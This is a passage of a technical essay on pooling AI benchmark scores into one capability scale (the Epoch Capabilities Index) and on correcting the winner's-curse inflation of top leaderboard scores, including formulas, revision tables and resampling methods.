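9. Require scores on at least four ECI benchmarks. Keep a dated waiting list of models that fall short, and mark the latest three months of the series as provisional.
10. If several models released on one day beat the previous record, count only the strongest.
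11. Publish, next to the series, a list of notable releases that have no score.
12. Write down the rules, with the date, before calculating anything. After any change, recalculate the whole series from one download and show the old and new versions together.

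## Putting models that took different tests on one scale

Most models that meet an entry rule have few tests in common. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind ECI, using 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Testing every model on every benchmark would have produced 6,802 scores, so about four in five were missing.

Models take different tests mainly because benchmarks saturate. According to Epoch AI, the best models tend to max out a benchmark within one to three years. Evaluators then move to harder tests, and they rarely run old models on the new tests or new models on the old ones. An early ECI table, whose newest model dates from September 2025, shows the resulting gaps for three mathematics benchmarks. GSM8K contains school word problems, OTIS Mock AIME imitates an American competition paper, and FrontierMath has problems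 at or near research level. GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K and 1% on OTIS. GPT-5 scored 87% on OTIS and 25% on FrontierMath but had no GSM8K score. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, had only a GSM8K score, 54%.

Averaging each model's available scores would put GPT-5 at 56% and Mistral 7B at 54%. The two look nearly equal because GPT-5 took much harder tests.

### Ways to bridge the gaps

A forecaster can avoid the problem by relying on one benchmark that stays useful for a long time. A benchmark stays useful longer if its tasks vary widely in difficulty. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, the first of the ARC puzzle tests, have the same overall difficulty on the ECI scale, 145.4. But Epoch AI estimates that a model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. If these ranges are centred on 145.4, WeirdML's runs from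 about 128 to 163 and ARC-AGI's from about 139 to 152. The records in the September 2026 table run from 136.64 to 162.48. WeirdML could have tracked nearly all of them, while ARC-AGI would have stopped separating the leaders well by November 2025. A WeirdML series would still measure only one kind of skill, and would include only the models that somebody had run on it.

Another option is to keep only models with a complete set of scores. This makes a simple average meaningful but discards much of the data. No model in the early ECI table has a score on all three of the mathematics benchmarks above, so the rule would leave nothing to compare. It works better over a short period with a small set of current tests that one evaluator runs on every major release.

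Chaining keeps more of the data. The forecaster takes two benchmarks that some models share, works out how scores on one correspond to scores on the other, and then does the same for the next pair. The steps are easy to follow, but an error in one conversion carries over to all the later ones, and the result can depend on which models happened to take both benchmarks in a pair.

A joint statistical model uses all the links at once, estimating a capability for each AI model and a difficulty for each benchmark together. Epoch AI compares this to chess, where puzzles as well as players can have ratings. Dozens of routes may connect two models, so one odd score has a limited effect on how they compare. For a series that covers several years and many developers, the joint model is the best of these options, but it needs more assumptions than the others.

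### The joint model step by step

Ho and colleagues assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

- score(m, b) is the share of the available marks, from 0 to 1, that model *m* gets on benchmark *b*.
- C_m is the capability of model *m*.
- D_b is the difficulty of benchmark *b*. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.
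- α_b is the slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes the difficulty.
- σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

On this curve, raising a score from 20% to 80% takes 2.77/α_b units of capability. The slope α_b on the ECI scale is 0.21 for ARC-AGI and 0.08 for WeirdML, which gives the 13 and 35 points mentioned above. A model at ECI 140 should score about 25% on ARC-AGI, and one at 150 about 72%. On WeirdML, the same models should score 39% and 59%.

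To estimate the unknowns, Ho and colleagues start every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. A least-squares routine then adjusts them together to minimize the sum of the squared differences between observed and predicted scores. The sum includes only scores that exist, so nobody has to guess the missing ones. The routine estimates 255 numbers (179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes) from 1,324 scores, or about five scores for each number.

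The routine also penalizes large parameter values, with a penalty strength of 0.1. Without this penalty, the capability estimate for a model with perfect scores on all its tests would grow without limit. The curve approaches 100% but never reaches it, so a higher capability would always fit slightly better.

The scores don't determine the scale's starting point or the size of its units. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the differences between them, and therefore the predictions, unchanged. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense language understanding, to 0 and its slope to 1.

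ECI uses its two fixed models instead. On the paper's scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so a difference of 0.84 equals 20 ECI points. o3's capability of 2.51 then converts to 146.7, close to the 146.76 in the table behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

Ho and colleagues already applied the four-benchmark minimum, so that the remaining models had enough benchmarks in common to put the benchmarks on one scale. They tried other cut-offs and got very similar results. Epoch AI's current method is stricter and requires at least four of a model's scores to lie between 10% and 90% after normalisation. This could delay a new record, because a model that scores above 90% on nearly every benchmark gets no ECI value until someone runs it on harder ones.

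### Comparing two models through a third

Suppose model P took only an easy test, model R took only a hard one, and model Q took both. Both tests have a slope of 0.1.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | – |
| Q | 80% | 20% |
| R | – | 60% |

Turning the formula round gives a model's distance from a test's difficulty:

C_m − D_b = ln(s / (1 − s)) / α_b,

where *s* is the score. P scored 50% on the easy test, so its capability equals that test's difficulty. Q's 80% puts it ln(4)/0.1, or 13.9 points, above P. Q's 20% on the hard test puts it 13.9 points below that test's difficulty, which makes the hard test 27.7 points harder than the easy one. R's 60% puts it another 4.1 points up. R is therefore about 31.8 points more capable than P, though their percentages differ by only ten.

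The result depends heavily on Q's score. If Q had scored 25% on the hard test, the gap between P and R would shrink by 2.9 points. The effect is larger near the bottom of the curve, where a change in Q's score from 1% to 2% would move the gap by 7 points. On a short test, a single lucky answer can raise a score by that much.

The real data contain a weak link of this kind between GSM8K and OTIS. In the early ECI table, only five models have scores on both: two versions of GPT-4, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1-8B. They scored between 82% and 92% on GSM8K and between 1% and 7% on OTIS, so all five are near the top of the GSM8K curve and the bottom of the OTIS curve. Their order also differs between the two benchmarks. Llama 3.1-8B scored ten percentage points below the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on GSM8K but two points above it on OTIS.

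Rounding makes this worse, because GPT-4's published 1% could be anything from 0.5% to 1.5%. The two models that fix the ECI scale scored 7% and 87% on OTIS, which implies a slope of about 0.22. At that slope, the rounding range alone spans about 5 ECI points. A chain from Mistral 7B to GPT-5 through these two tests would be close to useless. The joint model can still place them at 112 and 150 because the other 36 or so benchmarks link them more reliably.

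The LessWrong post *A benchmark is a sensor* roughly estimates how precisely one benchmark can place a model on the scale. In its toy calculation, a score of 50% on the private part of FrontierMath's hardest tier implies an ECI of 161.6, plus or minus 0.75, while a score of 95% implies 176, plus or minus 4. The post describes the assumptions behind its curves as very simplified, but the greater uncertainty near 100% follows directly from their S-shape. A new record therefore needs support from tests on which the model got middling scores, because scores near 100% are weak evidence of how far ahead it is.

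### How well the scale holds up

The fitted curves match the scores behind them fairly well. Ho and colleagues report an average R² (the share of variation that a prediction accounts for) of 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 0.81 on those with more than 40. As a more demanding check, they took about 60% of the models whose time horizons METR had measured and fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon. They then used the line to predict the rest, with an R² of 0.85.

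Single benchmarks generally did worse. GPQA Diamond had an R² of 0.75, and the median was 0.62 across the 18 benchmarks that shared at least five models with METR's data. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but on only about ten models. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², so predicting the average for every model would have been more accurate.

An R² of 0.85 is good evidence that the scale gets the broad rise over several years right, but much weaker evidence about neighbouring records. Capability and time horizon have both climbed steeply with release date, and any two measures that do so will correlate strongly even if they rank this month's models differently.

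A capability scale can rank models correctly and still get the distances between them wrong. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a separate capability scale from 4,605 benchmark scores to track AI prices at constant quality. Zhu then removed the benchmarks flagged for contamination, where test material may have leaked into the models' training data. The old and new rankings were nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.998. But the estimated yearly change in prices shifted by 0.49 log points, compared with a headline fall of 0.73 log points a year, because the distances between models had changed.

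The order of the models determines which ones set records in a running maximum, but how fast the series rises and when it reaches a threshold depend on the distances between their scores. A forecaster who drops some benchmarks and finds the same list of records has checked only the order. Checking the threshold date requires refitting the scale without the doubtful benchmarks and seeing how far the date moves.

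### Where one scale misleads

Smaller models have more empty cells because Epoch AI tests frontier models first, as its *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* acknowledges. On the whole, this helps a running maximum, which uses only the frontier. Skipping a test because a model is obviously too strong or too weak for it also does little harm, since the formula already allows for that.

Missing scores are more harmful when they are from a model's weak subjects. If a developer publishes coding results and leaves out poor results on images, the joint model cannot account for the missing results and treats the coding scores as typical. Requiring at least four scores does little to prevent this if all four come from one field.

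A developer's private tests can fill some gaps, but on a different scale. Since Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's system cards have included an "Anthropic ECI", which adds the company's internal benchmarks to Epoch AI's method. The cards show the results only as a plot, and *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* read the values off it. These values include a capability estimate for Mythos Preview, which has no row in the September table. Before adding this estimate to the pooled series, a forecaster needs to convert it using models that have a score on both scales.

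The estimated difficulty of very hard benchmarks is probably too high. Ho and colleagues explain that few models do well on the newest tests, so most of the scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve, which makes its midpoint hard to estimate. In the early ECI table, no model scored above 27% on FrontierMath, so the upper three-quarters of the curve had to be inferred from the lowest quarter. If a test's estimated difficulty is too high, the first models to score well on it get capability estimates that are too high. The running maximum is then also too high until stronger models provide scores on the rest of the curve, and later revisions would tend to lower old records.

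The choice of benchmarks implicitly gives some skills more weight than others. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty makes the joint model count its evidence twice. The same thing happens, less visibly, when a collection includes several closely related tests, so a hub with many mathematics benchmarks favours models that are good at mathematics. Ho and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the benchmarks that a user trusts or needs. This is sensible for a threshold about a specific danger, as long as the forecaster sets the weights before seeing the records.

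Developers can also train models specifically to score well on the tests. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of downloadable models do this more aggressively, so the gap in capability between those models and closed ones could be larger than ECI shows. None of the thirteen records in the September table is a downloadable model, but a series for downloadable models alone would be more vulnerable to this problem.

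### Specialists and "Claudiness"

A single capability score summarises many skills, and developers emphasise different ones. Ho and colleagues found that on SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted from its capability estimate, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves interpreting images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and the Gemini models scored higher. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic trains more for code and Google DeepMind more for images.

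They also cite a 2025 analysis by Greg Burnham of nearly the same data. Burnham used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of scores along which models differ most. Two components accounted for most of the variation. One was close to the general capability that ECI measures. The other, which Burnham named "Claudiness", was strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics, a profile common among Claude models.

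The second component can decide who holds the record. In Lee's comparison, GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index but trails it on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scores 167. Epoch AI puts subject scores on the same scale as the general score, so Fable 5.1's software results are what one would expect from a model with a general score of 167. If evaluators had tested Fable 5.1 only on software, its general score would have been about 167, and Anthropic would have held the record.

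Claudiness has less effect on the date when any model first reaches a general score than on which company appears to have reached it first. The two models differ by only 2 or 3 points on either scale, about two months of progress at the recent rate. Dating a threshold in one field still requires a subject index. Epoch AI requires at least two benchmarks in a subject to give a subject score. Its cybersecurity index also includes tests that the general index leaves out, so a model can have a cybersecurity score without a general one. Two benchmarks is a very low minimum, and a record based on so few should have a wide margin of error.

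### Why old scores change

GPT-5.2 scores slightly higher than Gemini 3 Pro in the September 2026 table, but almost 2 points lower in the table from Epoch AI's acceleration analysis, whose newest model dates from 17 December 2025. The comparison below covers the two GPT-5.2 models and the eight records up to November 2025, which are the same in both tables.

| Model | Earlier table | September 2026 table | Change |
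|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 136.43 | 136.64 | +0.21 |
| o1 | 142.28 | 142.67 | +0.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 144.03 | 144.63 | +0.60 |
| o3 | 146.76 | 147.06 | +0.30 |
| o3-pro | 148.75 | 147.51 | −1.24 |
| GPT-5 | 150.00 | 150.00 | none (fixed point) |
| GPT-5 Pro | 150.33 | 150.29 | −0.04 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.99 | 153.06 | −0.93 |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.03 | 153.31 | +1.28 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | no score | 155.07 | – |

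The seven records that could move shifted by about half a point on average, which is more than some of the gaps between consecutive records. o3-pro's lead over o3 shrank from 2 points in the earlier table to less than half a point in the later one.

Adding a score for GPT-5.2 Pro changed the main series more than the reversal did. The running maximum at the end of 2025 rose from 153.99 in the earlier table to 155.07 in the September table. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell by almost a point, but GPT-5.2 Pro scored 2 points above it. The reversal does change a series that leaves out OpenAI's Pro models. In that series, Google DeepMind holds the record at the end of the year in the earlier table, and OpenAI holds it by a quarter of a point in the September table. The 90% intervals are 151.28–155.05 for Gemini 3 Pro and 151.68–155.05 for GPT-5.2, so the two models are almost equally likely to be ahead.

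Added scores are the most likely explanation for the reversal. The newest model in the earlier table came out less than a week after GPT-5.2, so GPT-5.2 probably had few results at that point. Its 90% interval narrowed from 8 points in that table to 3.4 in September, and Gemini 3 Pro's narrowed from 6.8 to 3.8. By late September the index also had 20 more benchmarks than the earlier table. Epoch AI's switch to a Bayesian method did not cause the reversal, because it came after the September table. But Epoch AI may have changed smaller details, such as how it combines results from different reasoning settings (the earlier table labels GPT-5.2 with a single setting, "xhigh"), and nobody has published a breakdown of the change.

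Under the joint fit that Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes, results for other models also change the estimated difficulties and slopes, and those feed back into every capability. The two fixed models provide another route for revisions. An ECI score is

ECI_m = 130 + 20 × (C_m − C_Sonnet) / (C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet),

where C_Sonnet is the capability of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before rescaling. If new results shrink the estimated gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 by 5%, Claude Fable 5 rises from 162.48 to 164.19 without taking a single new test, while GPT-5 stays at 150. The further a model is from the fixed points, the more it moves. This makes the newest records, which matter most to a forecast, more sensitive to the fixed points than those of 2025.

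The average shift of about one point applied only to models stronger than GPT-4, and revisions have been much larger at the bottom of the scale. Baichuan2-13B, a weak model from September 2023, has 102.59 points in the September table but 92 on Epoch AI's later page *Baichuan2-13B*. The same page gives 103 for Mistral AI's model of 27 September 2023, down from 111.79. The change of method seems a likelier cause than retests that found both old models much worse. A series that starts in September 2024 avoids most of this problem, but the slope of one that reaches back to 2022 or 2023 could change noticeably from one download to the next.

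A forecaster can separate the effects of data and method by keeping every download and the code used with it. Running the old code on the new scores shows the effect of the added data, and running the new code on the old scores shows the effect of the change in method. Epoch AI's code is public, so the main difficulty is having saved the old scores. Those scores are also needed for a fair test of an earlier forecast, which has to start from the data that existed at the time, with its gaps and errors.

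### Question-level and Bayesian versions

The S-shaped curve comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. The theory is usually applied to individual questions, each with its own difficulty and slope, using data on whether each student answered correctly. Ho and colleagues apply the curve to whole benchmarks. For MMLU, a broad knowledge test, they use one average score instead of about 16,000 separate answers.

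With question-level data, dividing a benchmark in two would change nothing, because the questions and answers would be the same. Evaluators could also compare models that had taken different parts of a test, and find faulty questions by looking for ones that strong models fail and weak models pass. Ho and colleagues consider this approach promising, but they used average scores because many benchmarks publish nothing else, and they preferred a wide range of tests to more detail on a few. A question-level index would also need to limit the influence of long tests, since MMLU's 16,000 answers could outweigh those from a much harder test with a few dozen questions. For now, too little question-level data is available to build a pooled series across many developers this way, though the method suits a single evaluator with full records.

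Epoch AI's current Bayesian version still uses benchmark averages and the same curve, but it treats errors differently. It starts from wide ranges of possible values for every capability and difficulty and works out which combinations fit the scores. This produces a distribution of possible capability values for each model. Epoch AI reports the mean as the ECI score and the 5th and 95th percentiles as the interval. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) says the benefits are better-justified uncertainty and direct comparisons between models.

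Least squares treats a miss of five percentage points the same everywhere on the curve. The Bayesian version expects less noise near 0% and 100%. If μ is the expected score and σ_b the noise of benchmark *b* at the midpoint, the standard deviation is

2σ_b√(μ(1 − μ)).

For a benchmark with σ_b = 0.1, the standard deviation is 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50%, so a result of 45% is only half a standard deviation below expectation. At an expected score of 99%, the standard deviation is 2 points, so a result of 94% is 2.5 standard deviations below. The fit estimates σ_b separately for each benchmark, so a noisy test has less influence than a consistent one.

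This gives scores near the ceiling more influence than they had before, which has both benefits and drawbacks for a running maximum. The strongest models have many such scores, and part of the shortfall from 100% may come from faulty questions. Epoch AI describes the noise with a beta distribution, which can't produce scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so it first replaces those scores with 0.1% and 99.9%.

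The choice of 99.9% is partly arbitrary, and Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objected to it within a week of the announcement. Under the formula, on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, a score of 99.9% corresponds to a capability 11 points higher than a score of 99% does. A model's ECI changes far less, because it draws on all the model's scores, but a forecaster who refits the index should try several cut-offs and see whether the same models still set records.

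The Bayesian version also estimates the probability that one model is more capable than another. According to Bogaart and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra has a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. These probabilities are calculated on the assumption that the curve, the benchmarks and the single scale are right, so they leave out errors from a poor choice of tests. They still distinguish a clear new record from a near tie, which a list of central scores cannot do.

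## Why the highest score on a leaderboard is too high

A model's score depends partly on which tasks a benchmark includes. Another 500 tasks of the same kind would give a slightly different score. This luck is as likely to lower as to raise the score of a model chosen in advance, but it has probably raised the highest score on the leaderboard, because lucky scores are more likely to end up at the top. Statisticians call the resulting overstatement the winner's curse. The name comes from auctions, such as those for oil leases, in which the winner tended to be the bidder who had most overestimated the prize.

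### The size of the excess

Write each model's score as

X_j = μ_j + ε_j,

where μ_j is the average score that model *j* would get over all tasks of that kind, and ε_j is noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The winner's curse is the average value of ε for whichever model has the largest X.

In the simplest case, two equally able models have scores with independent, normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ. The higher score equals the midpoint of the two scores plus half the distance between them. The midpoint is right on average, and the distance averages 2σ/√π, so the higher score is too high by an average of σ/√π, or 0.56σ. With *J* equally able models, the probability that every noise term stays below xσ is Φ(x)^J, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. This probability falls as *J* grows, so the largest noise term tends to increase.

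| Equally able models | Expected excess | On 500 tasks at 79% success |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ | 1.0 points |
| 5 | 1.16σ | 2.1 points |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 2.8 points |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 4.6 points |

The last column uses figures close to the top of SWE-bench Verified in early 2026. For pass-or-fail tasks, σ is √(0.79 × 0.21 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. The excess grows slowly with the number of models and shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks.

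### Shared tasks and real gaps

On a real leaderboard the excess is smaller, partly because the models take the same tasks. If a benchmark happens to include many easy ones, every score rises and no model overtakes another. When the noise of any two models has correlation ρ, the expected excess for equally able models becomes

σ√(1 − ρ) × e_J,

where e_J is the multiplier from the table. For ten models, a correlation of 0.5 lowers the excess from 2.8 points to 2.0, and a correlation of 0.9 lowers it to 0.9. The shared luck still makes the top score wrong, but in either direction with equal probability.

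Real gaps in ability also reduce the excess, since a model that is far ahead wins with or without luck. For two models with independent noise whose true levels differ by Δ, the winner's average excess is

σ√2 × φ(Δ / (σ√2)),

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. With σ at 1.8 points, this gives 1.0 points for equal models, 0.8 for a gap of two points, 0.2 for a gap of five and almost nothing for a gap of ten. The number of entries on a leaderboard is therefore a poor guide to the inflation at its top. It matters much more how many of them could plausibly have come first.

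### Estimating the excess by resampling

Nobody knows the true gaps on a real leaderboard, so the formulas can't be applied directly. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate the excess from the task results instead. They start from a table with one row for each task and one column for each leaderboard entry. Each cell holds the entry's score on that task, from 0 to 1. Their method is a version of the bootstrap, which redraws the observed data many times to see how much a result would vary:

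1. Draw *m* of the benchmark's *N* tasks at random, with replacement. Keep each row whole, so that all entries face the same tasks. Xu and colleagues set *m* to N^0.9, rounded down, which is 268 for a benchmark of 500 tasks.
2. Rank the entries by their average scores on the drawn tasks.
3. Take the entry that comes first and subtract its score on the full benchmark from its score on the drawn tasks. The difference estimates how much luck helped it in this draw.
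4. Repeat the draw 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(m/N), because a small sample is noisier than the full benchmark. For 268 tasks out of 500, this factor is 0.73.

The same steps work for any position *k* on the leaderboard:

b̂(k) = √(m/N) × (1/B) × Σ_b [S_b(w_b) − S(w_b)].

Here *B* is the number of draws, w_b is the entry in position *k* in draw *b*, S_b(w_b) is its score in that draw, and S(w_b) is its score on the full benchmark. Subtracting b̂(1) from the top score gives the corrected score. The adjustment is estimated for the position, so it would be the same whichever entry held first place with these data.

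An ordinary bootstrap, which draws *N* tasks each time, underestimates the excess when entries are tied or nearly tied, which is where the winner's curse is largest. Suppose two entries are equally able but one leads by a point through luck. The bootstrap treats the observed scores as the true ones, so the lucky entry leads by a point on average across the draws and wins too often. This makes the contest look more one-sided than it was, and the winner's curse is smaller in one-sided contests. A larger benchmark doesn't solve this, because the lucky lead and the noise in the draws shrink at the same rate.

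Drawing fewer tasks makes each draw noisier without changing the lucky lead, so the tied entries have more equal chances of scoring highest. But if *m* is too small, the extra noise also hides real differences between entries.

Xu and colleagues prove that their method removes the leading part of the bias as a benchmark grows. The part that remains shrinks faster than 1/√N. The proof assumes a fixed set of entries and tasks drawn independently from one population. It also assumes that the entries form groups of exactly equal ability, with clear gaps between the groups. The proof allows different entries' results on the same task to be related in any way, which matters because models often fail the same tasks.

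Xu and colleagues describe the exact ties as an idealisation. The proof also assumes that *m* becomes a vanishing fraction of *N*, but here *m* is 268 and *N* is 500, so the fraction is 54%. At that size, the noise in a draw is only about 1.4 times the noise in the full benchmark, so a lucky lead still has some influence. The case for using the method on real leaderboards therefore depends mainly on how well it performs in tests.

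### Results on 14 benchmarks

Two of the 173 entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard of February 2026, both using Claude Opus 4.5, tied for first place at 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimate that this score is 0.90 percentage points too high, which puts the corrected score at 78.3%. The 0.90 is an average over the two tied positions, and the estimate for first place alone is 1.12 points.

The order at the top is also uncertain. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, with ties for first split among the tied entries. The third entry, with a raw score of 78.8%, came first in 26.4%.

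To form groups, Xu and colleagues give each entry a range of positions that covers at least 80% of its draws. They then go down the leaderboard, adding entries to a group as long as all the ranges in it share a position. The leading group contains 13 of the 173 entries with 80% ranges and 24 with 95% ranges.

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points. Seven of the 13 rises were smaller than the 0.90-point inflation. Those seven may still be real improvements, because the 0.90 comes from the 2026 leaderboard and may not fit earlier ones, and the score that each new leader beat was probably too high too. But rises this small are weak evidence that the new leader is better. The bias in a running maximum also builds up over time, which a single snapshot doesn't measure.

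The adjustments for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points over the 14 benchmarks. These six show the pattern:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Top score | Estimated excess | Entries in leading group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench Instruction Following | 50 | 81 | 86.78% | 3.86 | 19 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.00% | 3.07 | 5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.20% | 0.90 | 13 |
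| SWE-bench Pro | 395 | 14 | 44.30% | 0.87 | 4 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.25% | 0.18 | 1 |
| WildBench v2 | 988 | 63 | 79.81% | 0.09 | 2 |

The adjustment exceeded one point on seven of the 14 benchmarks, and 12 had more than one entry in the leading group. The two largest adjustments are on benchmarks with only 50 tasks. Tau2 Telecom has only 114 tasks, but its adjustment is small because its top entry scored well above the rest. Xu and colleagues estimate that SWE-bench Verified would need about 2,500 tasks to reduce its expected inflation to half a point.

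### How accurate the correction is

Xu and colleagues tested the method by splitting each benchmark's tasks in half at random, 200 times. They ranked the entries and applied the correction on one half, then looked up the winner's score on the other half. The winner's score on the second half is unbiased because that half played no part in choosing the winner. Across the 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the average gap between the winner's two scores from 2.38 points to 0.73. The 2.38-point gap is larger than it would be on the full benchmarks, because halving the number of tasks multiplies the bias by about 1.4.

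The method cut the gap from 1.96 to 0.18 points on SWE-bench Verified, but only from 7.83 to 3.22 on LiveBench Instruction Following. On Tau2 Airline it subtracted too much, turning an excess of 4.35 points into a shortfall of 1.59. It increased the average error on two benchmarks, Tau2 Telecom and the pooled version of LiveBench. Both have a single entry in the leading group, so there was little inflation to remove.

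Xu and colleagues tested the correction on simulated data, where the true scores are known. They fitted a statistical model to the SWE-bench Verified results, with an ability for each entry and a difficulty for each task, and used it to generate 100 artificial benchmarks. The winner's score was too high by 1.41 points on average before the correction and by 0.21 after it. The independent-noise formula gives 4.6 points for 100 equal models, more than three times the uncorrected error in the simulation, so shared task difficulty and real gaps in ability greatly reduce the error.

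The error in a single corrected score is still much larger than 0.21 points. The correction reduced the root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error that gives more weight to large misses, only from 1.97 to 1.55 points. It removes the tendency to be too high but not the chance error from using one particular set of tasks, so a forecaster still needs an interval around the corrected score.

The method can also subtract too much when the leader is clearly better. In an example with two models ten points apart on 500 tasks, the true bias was below 0.01 points, but the average adjustment was 0.18. Setting *m* to N^0.6, or 41 tasks, raised the adjustment to 0.82. No rule for choosing *m* is valid in general. On SWE-bench Verified, raising the exponent from 0.4 to 0.9 reduced the adjustment for first place from 1.91 to 1.12, and 0.9 gave the smallest adjustment on all 14 benchmarks. The published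 estimates are therefore at the cautious end of the range that Xu and colleagues tried.

The analysis also tested the assumption that tasks are independent. SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 tasks from 12 software projects, and a model that does well on one task from a project may do well on the others. Allowing for correlation between tasks from the same project raised the inflation only slightly, from 1.12 to 1.16 points, but reduced the leading group from 13 entries to four. A similar check raised Tau2 Telecom's adjustment from 0.18 to 1.05, although it used only three clusters of tasks.

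### Other corrections

In the same simulation, Xu and colleagues compared their method with three alternatives. The table gives the error remaining in the winner's score, in percentage points.

| Correction | Average error | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1.41 | 1.97 |
| Drawing fewer tasks than the benchmark has | +0.21 | 1.55 |
| Ordinary bootstrap | +0.46 | 1.62 |
| Shrinkage | +1.10 | 1.75 |
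| Repeated half-splits | +0.06 | 1.64 |

**Shrinkage** moves every score towards the average of the field and moves extreme scores the furthest. If true abilities have mean *M* and variance v², the corrected score in the simplest version is

M + (X − M) × v² / (v² + σ²).

Shrinkage works poorly on a leaderboard with a long tail of weak entries. Suppose true abilities have a standard deviation of 15 points and the top score is 25 points above the mean. With σ at 1.8 points, shrinkage lowers the top score by only about 0.4 points. The field's wide spread makes the fraction close to 1, even if the top entries are bunched together. That probably explains why shrinkage removed only 22% of the bias in the simulation. A forecaster could fit the formula to the leading models alone, but would have to choose them by their noisy scores.

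Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2019) note in *Inference on Winners* that the usual form of shrinkage corrects the winner's curse if true abilities follow the assumed bell curve, but may not otherwise. In their application, which selects neighbourhoods by estimated economic mobility, shrinkage reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

**Conditional inference**, the method they propose, corrects the winner's score by taking into account that it won. If the runner-up scored x₀, the winner must have scored higher, so its score follows a normal curve with everything below x₀ cut off. The corrected estimate is the true level at which the observed score would be the median of that cut-off curve. This makes the estimate equally likely to be too high or too low, whichever model wins.

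The correction depends strongly on the winner's lead. For a winning score of 79.2% and independent noise with σ = 1.8 points, the corrected estimate is still 79.2% if the lead is five points, but it falls to 78.7% if the lead is two points and 73.8% if it is 0.4. The last estimate is so low because a much weaker model would rarely win, and when it did, it would usually win by very little. The corrected estimate is right in the median but can still be far off in individual cases, and an adjustment of over five points is hard to use for a near tie.

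The intervals have the same problem, and their expected length is infinite. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) shows that for the winner to pass a significance test at the 10% level, its p-value must usually be below a tenth of the next smallest one. A strong runner-up therefore makes it very hard to establish anything about the winner.

An alternative is to widen the interval enough to cover all the candidates at once. For 50 models with independent noise, a 95% interval then grows from about ±3.6 points to ±6.0. It stays that wide even when the winner is far ahead, which wastes information. Andrews and colleagues' hybrid applies the conditional method inside this wide interval, so the result can never be wider than that interval. Its accuracy is guaranteed only on average over all possible winners, not separately for each one. That seems a good trade for a capability series,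 where any model may hold the record. *Inference for Losers* (Andrews, Bowen and colleagues, 2022) extends the corrections to every position in a ranking.

**Splitting the tasks** is the easiest correction to explain. The evaluator picks the top-scoring model on one half of the tasks and reports that model's score on the other half. The reported score is unbiased for the chosen model, but it uses half the data, so its noise rises from 1.8 to 2.6 points on a 500-task benchmark. The smaller selection half is also more likely to pick the wrong model. Averaging over 200 splits and rescaling to the full number of tasks reduces both problems, and the table shows this version. It left the smallest average error, but its adjustments varied more across artificial benchmarks than those of the resampling method.

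For a single benchmark with published task results, drawing fewer tasks is the best default among these methods. Testing the apparent winner on a fresh set of tasks would be better, if the evaluator can obtain one. ECI is harder to correct because its inputs are benchmark averages, and nobody can redraw tasks from an average.

### The best setting on each benchmark

All of these corrections deal with luck among the entries in the table, but not with choices someone made before filling it in, such as ECI's use of each model's best setting on every benchmark. If three settings are equally good and have independent noise, the highest of their scores is too high by 0.85σ on average, or 1.5 points on a 500-task benchmark at 79%. A correlation of 0.75 between the settings would halve that.

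Averaging over many benchmarks doesn't remove this bias, because the selection pushes the score up on each of them. The selection also favours models that evaluators ran at several settings over models they ran at only one.

The bootstrap can correct for this choice only if the table has a column for every setting, so that each draw repeats the choice among all three. If the evaluator has kept only the winning column, the draws can't repeat the choice, and the calculation treats the selected score as the result of a single attempt.

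### Private testing before publication

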